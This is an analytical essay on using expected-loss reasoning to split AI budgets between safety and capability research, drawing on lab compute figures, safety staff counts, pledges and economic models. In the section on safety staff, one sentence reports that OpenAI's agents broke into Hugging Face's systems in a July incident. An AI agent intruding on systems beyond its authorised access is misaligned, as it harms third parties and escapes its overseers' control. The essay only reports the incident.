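# Can expected-loss reasoning justify how AI budgets are split between safety and capability research?

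## What it means to justify a budget split by expected loss

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), governments and private donors divide money, staff and computing power between capability research and safety research. Capability research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, for instance by training larger models or finding better algorithms. Safety research mainly makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. These harms range from misuse, such as a system helping someone design a deadlier virus, to a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

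People who think safety research gets too little funding often argue from expected loss. An option's expected loss is the sum of how bad each possible outcome would be, weighted by its probability. For example, an option with a 10 percent chance of losing 600 and a 90 percent chance of losing nothing has an expected loss of 60. The rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. Benefits count as negative losses, so if a budget makes catastrophe less likely but delays a cure for a disease, the delay adds to that budget's expected loss.

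A yes-or-no precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying whenever the loss is more than 1 percent likely. A research budget is harder to justify this way, because developers already spend something on both safety and capability research and must decide how much to spend on each.

### What counts as safety

Published figures rarely list alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intended, separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company allocates its computing power, but the safety share combines alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Outside counts don't separate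 alignment either. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of papers and blog posts from three developers into safety, capabilities or other. Figures quoted as an "alignment budget" therefore usually cover safety research more broadly, and "safety budget" is the accurate term.

The border between safety and capability research is harder to draw. Anthropic put safety at about 6 percent of its research computing power, and according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, it classified work as capability research if it advanced both aims equally. Dean and Larsen (2026) use a stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for auditing how developers use their chips. They count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, however much it also helps safety,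 though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A laboratory that switched from Anthropic's rule to theirs could report a smaller safety share without changing any of its research. Estimates of what safety spending achieves therefore have to use the same definition of safety research as the measurements of that spending.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. It argued that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, and proposed judging research by whether it improves the balance between the two. That seems fair as a view of what research should aim for, but the question of how to split a budget remains, because a chip can't run two experiments at full capacity at the same time.

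### Three different budgets

People often conflate three budgets when they argue about whether safety research gets enough resources, and an answer for one does not settle the question for the others.

A laboratory's research budget is what one developer divides between capability and safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single developer that also uses its chips to serve paying customers. The model starts by assuming that 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all computing power but 9 percent of the computing power used for research. Computing power is also only one part of the budget. Safety research usually needs less of it than training frontier models does, as Infobae notes, so safety's share of chips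 is a poor measure of its share of staff.

Society's total spending on reducing AI risk is a different quantity. Jones measures it as a share of national income, and in his model this spending reduces consumption but does not reduce capability research. Society could spend far too little on reducing AI risk even if one laboratory divides its fixed stock of chips and people about correctly between safety and capability research.

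A donor's next grant is a small addition to what everyone else already spends. The donor cannot move chips from one team to another, and the money would otherwise probably go to some other cause. The grant's value therefore depends on what it adds. If a laboratory would have paid for the same project anyway, the grant adds little safety, however large the overall shortfall in safety spending may be.

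### The rule for the best split

The laboratory has a budget of 100 units to divide between safety and capability research. Let p be the probability of catastrophe and D the harm it would cause, measured in the same units as the benefits of capability research. The expected loss of any split is p × D minus those benefits.

Now move one unit from capability research to safety research. The extra safety work lowers p by some amount a, which removes a × D of expected loss. The benefit b that the unit would have produced in capability research disappears. And if that capability work would itself have raised the probability of catastrophe, by an amount r, giving it up removes a further r × D. The move lowers the total when

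a × D > b − r × D

Another unit of the budget should move from capability to safety research as long as the expected loss it would remove is larger than the net benefit it would have produced as capability research. Normally, each unit moved makes the next one less useful in safety and increases the benefit lost by taking it from capability. The gap therefore closes, and the best split is where the two amounts are equal.

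Hardly anyone has a direct sense of how large a is. It is easier to discuss as a risk elasticity, e: the percentage fall in the probability of catastrophe when safety spending rises by one percent. If safety research now has s units, one more unit is an increase of 100/s percent, so a is approximately e × p / s. Writing v for the net benefit on the right-hand side, the rule becomes

e × p × D / s > v

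Jones derives the same condition for society's budget, with consumption in the place of capability research. At the optimum, the last dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk that dollar would buy, times the value of the future life it protects. This implies that the ratio of risk-reduction spending to consumption equals the elasticity, times the probability of catastrophe, times the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. His rough figures are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which multiply to 1.8 percent. The 180 comes from dividing the $10 million that US agencies routinely use as the value of a life by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person. The 1 percent is a benchmark for a risk that Jones describes as uncertain. The 0.01 has the least support, since he calls a value at least that high plausible but offers no measurement.

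### Marginal and average returns

The rule depends only on marginal returns, meaning what the next unit of spending achieves. The average return, which is everything achieved so far divided by the units spent, can differ widely from the marginal return. For example, Gan assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of the computing power behind them, so the next unit of computing power adds half as much value as the average unit.

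A 100 to 1 ratio of capability to safety spending isn't enough to show whether the split is right, because it compares totals rather than what more safety spending would achieve. If the safety budget already covers every useful experiment anyone can think of, adding to it would achieve nothing, and the split would be right even if the catastrophe were enormous. But if safety teams are dropping promising projects because they lack chips, the split is probably wrong, and it might still be wrong at 2 to 1.

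Jones works out when a society should spend nothing on reducing the risk, which is the most lopsided split possible. He multiplies three numbers, which are the share of mitigable risk (the part that spending could remove) that one year's entire GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best budget is zero. His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, even though the catastrophe would be just as likely and just as terrible.

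In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much consumption society should give up every year to make a good outcome certain. They compare the result with the very small sums spent on safety, point to the billions that developers spend on capabilities, and call the underinvestment "colossal". They may be right, but their estimate is for removing the whole risk. Their conclusion also requires that more safety spending would remove a good part of that risk, and they seem to pass over this premise too quickly.

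Information security has a standard result on the same point. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending prevents breaches, the best investment never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against. The best investment is often far less, because the last vulnerabilities cost the most to remove. A large expected loss therefore raises the maximum worth spending but doesn't determine how much less than that to spend.

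The safety budget is the s in the rule's denominator, so for a given elasticity, a smaller budget makes the next unit of spending more effective. But the elasticity can change with the budget, so a value taken from one level of spending can't be assumed to hold at another. In Jones's baseline, it is 0.275 at the level of spending the model recommends. The same formula gives about 0.03 at 1 percent of GDP and about 0.003 at 0.1 percent. Marginal returns in the model are still highest at the lowest levels of spending, because the small elasticity is divided by a smaller s.

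### An illustration with 100 units

The figures that follow are an illustration and estimate nothing. Safety research receives 6 of 100 units, catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent, and a unit of capability work is worth 1, net of any danger it brings. Moving a unit to safety pays when

e × 0.10 × D / 6 > 1

The break-even value of D, at which moving the unit and leaving it are equally good, is 60 divided by e. With an elasticity of 0.1, the seventh unit of safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to about 9.83 percent, and the break-even D is 600. With an elasticity of 0.01 the same unit cuts it only to about 9.98 percent, and the break-even D is 6,000. (The rule is exact only for small moves, and a whole unit is a big step from a base of six. Holding the elasticity constant over the full step puts the break-even values nearer 650 and 6,500.)

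Someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe at 2,000 should move the unit if the elasticity is 0.1, but not if it is 0.01. Tenfold uncertainty about the productivity of safety research therefore creates tenfold uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe must be to justify the move. Thinking more carefully about D does not narrow that uncertainty.

A tenfold range of elasticities is reasonable, since Jones's paper alone covers a wider one. Its worked scenarios use values from 0.058 to 0.70, and its rough calculation uses 0.01.

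| Elasticity | Origin of the value | Risk after the seventh unit | Break-even D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Jones, rough calculation | 9.98% | 6,000 |
| 0.058 | Jones, lowest scenario | 9.90% | about 1,030 |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 9.83% | 600 |
| 0.275 | Jones, baseline | 9.54% | about 220 |
| 0.70 | Jones, highest scenario | 8.83% | about 86 |

None of these values was measured. The scenario figures follow from parameters that Jones chose, and each holds at its scenario's optimal spending level, which is always at least several percent of GDP. They show how much the conclusion can change with assumptions that one economist thought worth trying.

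The probability of catastrophe affects the result in the same way. If it is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, every break-even value in the table is ten times higher.

The dangers of capability research can matter more than either. Suppose a unit of capability work brings a gross benefit of 1 but also raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The break-even D then falls from 600 to about 460 at an elasticity of 0.1, and from 6,000 to 1,500 at an elasticity of 0.01. Doubt about the returns to safety research matters much less here, because taking the unit away from capability research already lowers the risk. Once D passes 2,000, leaving the unit idle would be better than using it for capability research, and the argument supports slowing down whether or not safety researchers can use the resources.

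To apply the rule to a real budget, someone has to specify the size of the risk, the loss from the catastrophe, the returns to safety research, and the benefits and dangers of capability research. They also have to decide whose losses count, which is partly a moral question. A firm that counts only its own losses will use a much smaller D than a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety by competing firms as a familiar mechanism and tries to estimate its size.

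## How staff, money and computing power are divided now

Applying the rule for the best split requires knowing how much safety research receives today. The most direct measurement is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Staff counts, financial filings and grant records also help, but they measure different things, and most cover only one or a few developers.

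### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate covers only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety's share would look smaller than usual if a large training run started that week, and larger if the week fell between runs. The estimate is also self-reported. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor such figures from inside the company. It also expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

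The way Anthropic classified its work probably matters more than the choice of week. According to Reuters reporter Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company called its figures conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. How conservative the figures are depends on the size of this overlap. If the overlap was 10 percent of research computing, safety's share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if half of the overlap counted as safety, and 16 percent if all of it did.

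The rule is less conservative in another respect, because work that Anthropic judged to help safety somewhat more than capability presumably counted entirely as safety. Dean and Larsen's stricter rule would not allow this.

A strict definition of capability research is useful when the aim is to limit it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one that would sooner count harmless work as capability than miss real capability work, because a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel what it does. The same definition would undercount safety work in an estimate of the safety budget. A single published share can't serve both purposes well, but reporting work that is both safety and capability research as a separate category would help with both.

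### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, alongside the 6 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it means. Soni describes it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats the 12 percent as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research on any topic.

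Soni's reading is the most likely one. Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, and both reporters wrote within a day of the release, while the EconoTimes article appeared more than five weeks later. (Ghaffary's "safety monitoring" does seem too narrow, since the category also covers alignment and interpretability research.)

On that reading, safety gets less than 6 percent of the computing used for the rest of Anthropic's research. If AI-run research used a quarter of the research computing, for example, safety would get 4 percent of the other three quarters.

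The difference bears on whether automated research will speed up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, which are mainly capability benchmarks, may not show this. A safety share twice as high in AI-run research would be mildly reassuring, but it covers only inputs in one week at one company. A chip running automated capability experiments could also yield more progress than one running automated safety experiments.

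### Computing power in Anthropic's accounts

The 6 percent leaves out the computing power that serves customers. Figures for that became available in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a breakdown. The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

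| Use of computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27 percent of the spending in 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Gan reports the rest of the 2026 spending, at least 73 percent. His model starts from a customer share of 45 percent, which is close to Anthropic's share in 2025 but well above its share in 2026.

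The two sources can be combined into a rough estimate. If safety took 6 percent of the $5.93 billion, it received about $360 million of computing power in six months, or 4 percent of everything Anthropic spent on computing. This assumes that one week's share held for all six months. It also treats all internal use as research, although some of it was probably ordinary office work done with Claude. The estimate could easily be wrong by a third, but not by a factor of ten unless the 6 percent figure is badly off.

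The same arithmetic shows that safety's computing budget can grow rapidly while its share stays constant. If safety had also received 6 percent in the first half of 2025, that would have been about $70 million, and its budget would have grown fivefold in a year. The rule for the best split uses the amount spent, so a fivefold increase can matter even if the share does not change.

The filing does not explain how the company divides computing power between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware. It describes computing power as one pool shared by all workloads, and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded what is available. Any chip used for safety research could therefore be serving customers instead.

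Money is much less scarce than computing power. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. A company with that much money could hire more safety researchers or fund outside groups without cutting anyone else's salary budget, but it could not give those researchers more chips this month without taking them from another team or from customers. Decisions about how to divide money and computing power therefore need separate justifications, and dividing computing power involves the harder trade-off.

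Anthropic's figures can't be generalized to the whole industry. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its computing power for inference, which means running finished models. At Google and Meta, frontier AI shares chips with cloud customers and with the systems that recommend ads and videos. The total that goes to frontier AI at these companies is uncertain, so any estimate of safety's share of it would be a guess.

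### Counting safety staff

The best available figure for staff comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist turned to Glass.ai after the four companies declined to provide their own numbers, and reported the count in a March 2026 column that Mint carried.

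Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including security and the prevention of psychological harm to users as well as alignment. Its search included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", people in bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people would not appear in a company's own count of its safety researchers. But a search of public profiles also misses people who have no profile, or whose profile is out of date or deliberately vague.

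Three of the four companies objected that the estimate was too low, but none offered another number. The fourth, xAI, did not reply. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many of its staff work daily on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety is embedded across its key teams. Counting job titles can't show whether this is true, but the companies could have checked by surveying how their staff spend their time, so their refusal to give figures weakens the objection somewhat.

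The staff count also has a different denominator from the computing estimate. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research computing only. Anthropic's 119 safety staff would be 6 percent of a research staff of about 2,000. If the company had fewer researchers than that at the time of the count, safety had a larger share of its researchers than of its research computing. The 119 are only 2.2 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi reports for the end of September, but they were counted in March, six months earlier, and the company was growing fast.

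OpenAI has since published a measure of staff effort, though not as a share of the total. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Part of the rise came from new hires and the rest from transfers of existing researchers. Growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

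We can't convert the 77 percent rise into a budget share without knowing the starting level. If safety and alignment took 5 percent of research effort in January and all other work stayed constant, the share in September would be about 8.5 percent. If all other work had also grown by 77 percent, the share would still be 5 percent. The rise does show that a large developer can redirect staff towards safety within months, which counts against claims that the present division is fixed.

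Staff counts are also becoming a poorer measure of research effort because researchers now use coding agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices the company charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. Two teams with equal headcounts could now have very different amounts of research labour. A measure of safety's share would therefore have to count both the agents and the people directing them.

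### Donors, governments and publications

Spending by donors and governments is harder to total than spending by laboratories, because donors and governments publish grants and programme budgets one at a time and don't share a definition of safety. Two older grants show how much the definition can matter. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, which could pay for capability work as well as safety work. In 2019 it committed $55 million to found a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology policy. Both grants appear in histories of AI safety funding, though neither was solely for technical safety research.

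Government spending is similarly hard to classify. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises the government and funds outside research. Its whole budget is public spending on AI risk, but only part of it pays for safety research. A total for the field therefore depends heavily on which spending it includes. Adding that total to the laboratories' figures could also count some money twice, since some public and philanthropic funding buys computing power or staff time at organisations that other counts already cover.

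Anyone can count publications, but safety's share of them is better suited to following one laboratory over time, as long as its publication policy stays the same, than to estimating a budget. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts the titles of papers that laboratories choose to release, and Mint's column notes that AI companies typically refuse to share details of how they develop their powerful models. If they hold back capability results more often than safety results, safety's share of publications will exceed its share of the research. A paper also counts once whether it took one person a month or a large team a year.

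### Why published ratios differ so widely

People online cite ratios of capability to safety spending as far apart as 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1. Much of the gap can come from which total safety spending is compared with. The table below compares three totals with the estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety computing, doubled to about $710 million to cover a full year. The last row adds the staff count.

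| Safety figure | Compared with | Ratio of total to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety computing | Its training, research and internal computing | about 17 to 1 |
| Anthropic's safety computing | All its computing | about 25 to 1 |
| Anthropic's safety computing | World capital spending on AI | about 1,400 to 1 |
| Safety staff at four laboratories | All their employees | about 29 to 1 |

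The third ratio uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that capital spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. If a donor's budget of $100 million replaces Anthropic's safety computing in the comparison, the ratio becomes about 10,000 to 1, although nothing about the laboratories has changed.

Capital spending is a misleading denominator for calculating safety's share of AI budgets. It buys equipment that will run for several years, while a safety budget usually covers one. Most of that equipment isn't used for frontier research either. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and they use part of their share to serve customers. Comparing one company's safety spending with worldwide capital spending also leaves out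 every other company's safety spending.

For a laboratory's decision, the appropriate denominator is its research budget, or all its computing power if customers could give some up. For society's decision, Jones compares spending with national income. The $1 trillion figure is not the right denominator for either decision, but it shows the scale of the money a government could tax or redirect.

### Pledges and rules

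In 2023 OpenAI publicly committed a share of its computing power to safety when it announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Mint's column describes the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing power. Gan describes it more exactly as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years.

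The difference between the two versions became large because OpenAI grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 stock is 20,000 chips, which would be 1.2 percent of the stock two years later. The real figure may be higher, since "secured" could include chips on order. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, safety research could have ended up with a small share of its computing power.

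Within a year of the announcement, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and both of its leaders had left. The people responsible for such a voluntary pledge can therefore leave long before its term ends. These events don't show how much of the promised computing power the team received before it closed, or what other safety teams received afterwards.

No government seems to have set a binding minimum share for safety research. The European Union's AI Act gives developers duties such as testing their most capable models and reporting serious incidents, but it lets them set their own research budgets. In the United States, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described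 it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The reported terms don't include such a minimum.

Gan mentions two proposals for minimum shares. One, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The other, a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues, is for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety. Either would require a way to check what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours and other details, then publish the totals by category. They concede that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies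 try to evade it. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error would be larger than Anthropic's safety share. A limit on capability research might still work with an error of that size, but a minimum of 5 or 10 percent for safety would be very hard to enforce.

### The next unit

These figures all measure totals, shares or growth rather than marginal returns, so they don't show whether Anthropic's safety teams are short of chips or of good experiments.

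Some of the missing information would be fairly easy to collect. A laboratory could publish how much computing power its safety teams requested and received, along with short descriptions of the best projects it turned down. It could also ask researchers directly. OpenAI did something similar in a survey on the value of coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power to avoid losing the best agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 percent of the team's staff. Asking safety researchers a similar question about additional chips would show how much they value additional computing power.

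Researchers' answers would still measure how useful they expect the chips to be for their own work, while the expected-loss rule requires an estimate of how much the chips would reduce the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI could learn something about that from its 77 percent increase in safety and alignment workweeks. It could compare what those teams found, fixed or prevented before and after the increase, and estimate how much of the difference the additional work explains. No developer, including OpenAI, has published such an estimate yet.

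## The case for spending far more on safety

Economists who argue for much larger safety budgets start from the size of the loss, because developers haven't published estimates of how much safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. They take the sums that governments already spend to save lives, apply them to a catastrophe that could kill everyone, and calculate the budget this would justify if safety work were moderately productive. Jones gives the most detailed version of this argument and arrives at budgets of several percent of national income, even though he counts only people alive today.

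### What governments pay to save a life

US agencies value lives by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers can measure this by asking people directly or by observing choices, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

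If a life is valued at $10 million, Jones's figure, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people can spread the payment over those years, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of their income a year. This is the most they would pay to eliminate the risk, so the best budget is smaller if spending only reduces it.

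The agencies' figures come from risks of around one in 10,000, and Jones applies them to a risk a hundred times larger. People can't keep paying the same amount per unit of risk as the risk grows, because the payments would soon use up their income. His full model allows for this by making each further dollar taken from consumption reduce well-being more than the last.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He grants that 4 percent may not have been the right amount, and leaves the point open again in an article from his employer, Stanford GSB (2026). In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, society would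 have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

The pandemic is good evidence that people accept large economic losses to avoid a risk of death below 1 percent, but much weaker evidence that spending on AI safety would work. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own risk of infection, while a taxpayer who funds interpretability research can't be sure that it will make them safer.

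### Jones's model

In the model, a society divides its resources between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best budget, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the risk elasticity times the risk times the value of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses this condition to get his rough estimate of 1.8 percent, which he treats as a lower bound.

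The elasticity and the risk both change as spending rises, so the full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve:

remaining risk = unavoidable risk + mitigable risk × e^(−kx)

The share of GDP spent each year is x, and k determines how quickly spending reduces risk. Jones sets k using a more intuitive number, ξ (xi), the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. If ξ is 0.5 and the period is ten years, spending 10 percent of GDP a year adds up to one year's GDP and removes half of the mitigable risk. Spending 20 percent a year removes three quarters of it.

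| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that is mitigable | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Length of the period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

With the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP in each year of the decade, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best budget falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent and rises to 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. The lowest result among the variations Jones reports is 5.9 percent, when only a fifth of the risk can be mitigated. If the period is 20 years, the best budget is 10.2 percent, because more years of spending can make up for less spending in each.

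Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When he raised the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 13 percent.

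The average of these best budgets is not the best budget under uncertainty. A society has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation resembles the real world. To apply expected-loss reasoning, it would have to compare each possible budget's results across all the simulations, including those in which the money achieves almost nothing.

### How much depends on the productivity of spending

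Nobody has measured ξ, so it matters how far the result depends on it. In Jones's model, the best share x solves

e^(kx) = k × mitigable risk × 122 × (1 − x)²

Jones gets the 122 by reducing the value of life from 180 to 135, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, and then discounting the result by 1 percent a year. The table below gives solutions for different values of ξ, with everything else at its baseline value. Jones publishes the results for ξ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the other rows are additional calculations from his equation.

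| ξ | Best share of GDP | Mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 13.6% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 6.9% | 96% |

The best share rises from nothing to 13.6 percent as ξ goes from 0.15 to 0.3, and well-informed people could easily disagree about where in that narrow range the true value lies. Above 0.5 the best share falls again, because highly productive spending soon removes most of the mitigable risk and further spending adds little. A small best share can therefore mean either that safety research hardly works or that it works very well. The Gordon–Loeb result in information security, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies to controls on AI agents, also depends on diminishing returns to protection.

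ξ is easier to judge at a more realistic level of spending. At the threshold of 0.15, spending 1 percent of GDP (roughly $280 billion in the United States) every year for a decade would remove only 1.6 percent of the mitigable risk. Many people who think safety research works at all would expect more from that much money, which is a point in favour of Jones's conclusion.

### Paying for all ten years

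Jones's percentages nevertheless seem too high for a risk of 1 percent. In the baseline case, a person with average consumption of $56,000 gives up 15.8 percent of it for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The spending share applies to consumption over the whole ten-year period, but the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. If both were in ten-year periods, the value of life would be 18 instead of 180. Jones's opening argument, by contrast, spreads the cost over the years. If only half of a 1 percent risk could be mitigated, that argument would limit the budget to about 6 percent of income a year, below the 15.8 percent his equation gives.

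With the units corrected, the best budget at baseline is zero. The test for zero spending described earlier gives 0.3 instead of 3, and spending is worthwhile only if ξ exceeds about 0.81. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year over ten years. That would still be about $33 billion a year in the United States, but the figure depends on the assumed elasticity of 0.01.

The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's results for a ten-year period now apply to risks ten times as large. The best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent. These risks match the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites, though the whole risk would have to fall within ten years. His argument therefore still supports spending several percent of GDP if we accept those answers, but not if we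 put the risk at 1 percent and keep his other assumptions.

Counting future people also restores part of the case. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, his published share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With the units corrected, the same addition raises the best share at a 1 percent risk from zero to about 5 percent. Correcting the units would also lower the simulation averages, but finding out by how much would require rerunning the simulations.

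The baseline result of zero spending also depends on the assumed returns to safety spending. Jones assumes that even the first dollar has a limited effect and that returns then fall quite slowly. If a few early projects were far more productive than later ones, some spending would be worthwhile even if a budget of several percent of GDP were not.

### Governments that count only people alive today

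Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal. Their argument avoids the problem with units because they compare total costs with total benefits. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count. An argument that gives overwhelming weight to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would reject such a policy.

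Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the package's cost.

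The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. To defend it, they imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate, the department's main value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

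AI safety and governance account for at most about $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest goes to biological threats. The total could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. At the same value per unit of risk reduction, $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 10 percent for existential risk from AI over a century, or about 1 percent per decade at a constant rate. The AI spending would have to remove about one part in 700 of the risk for one decade.

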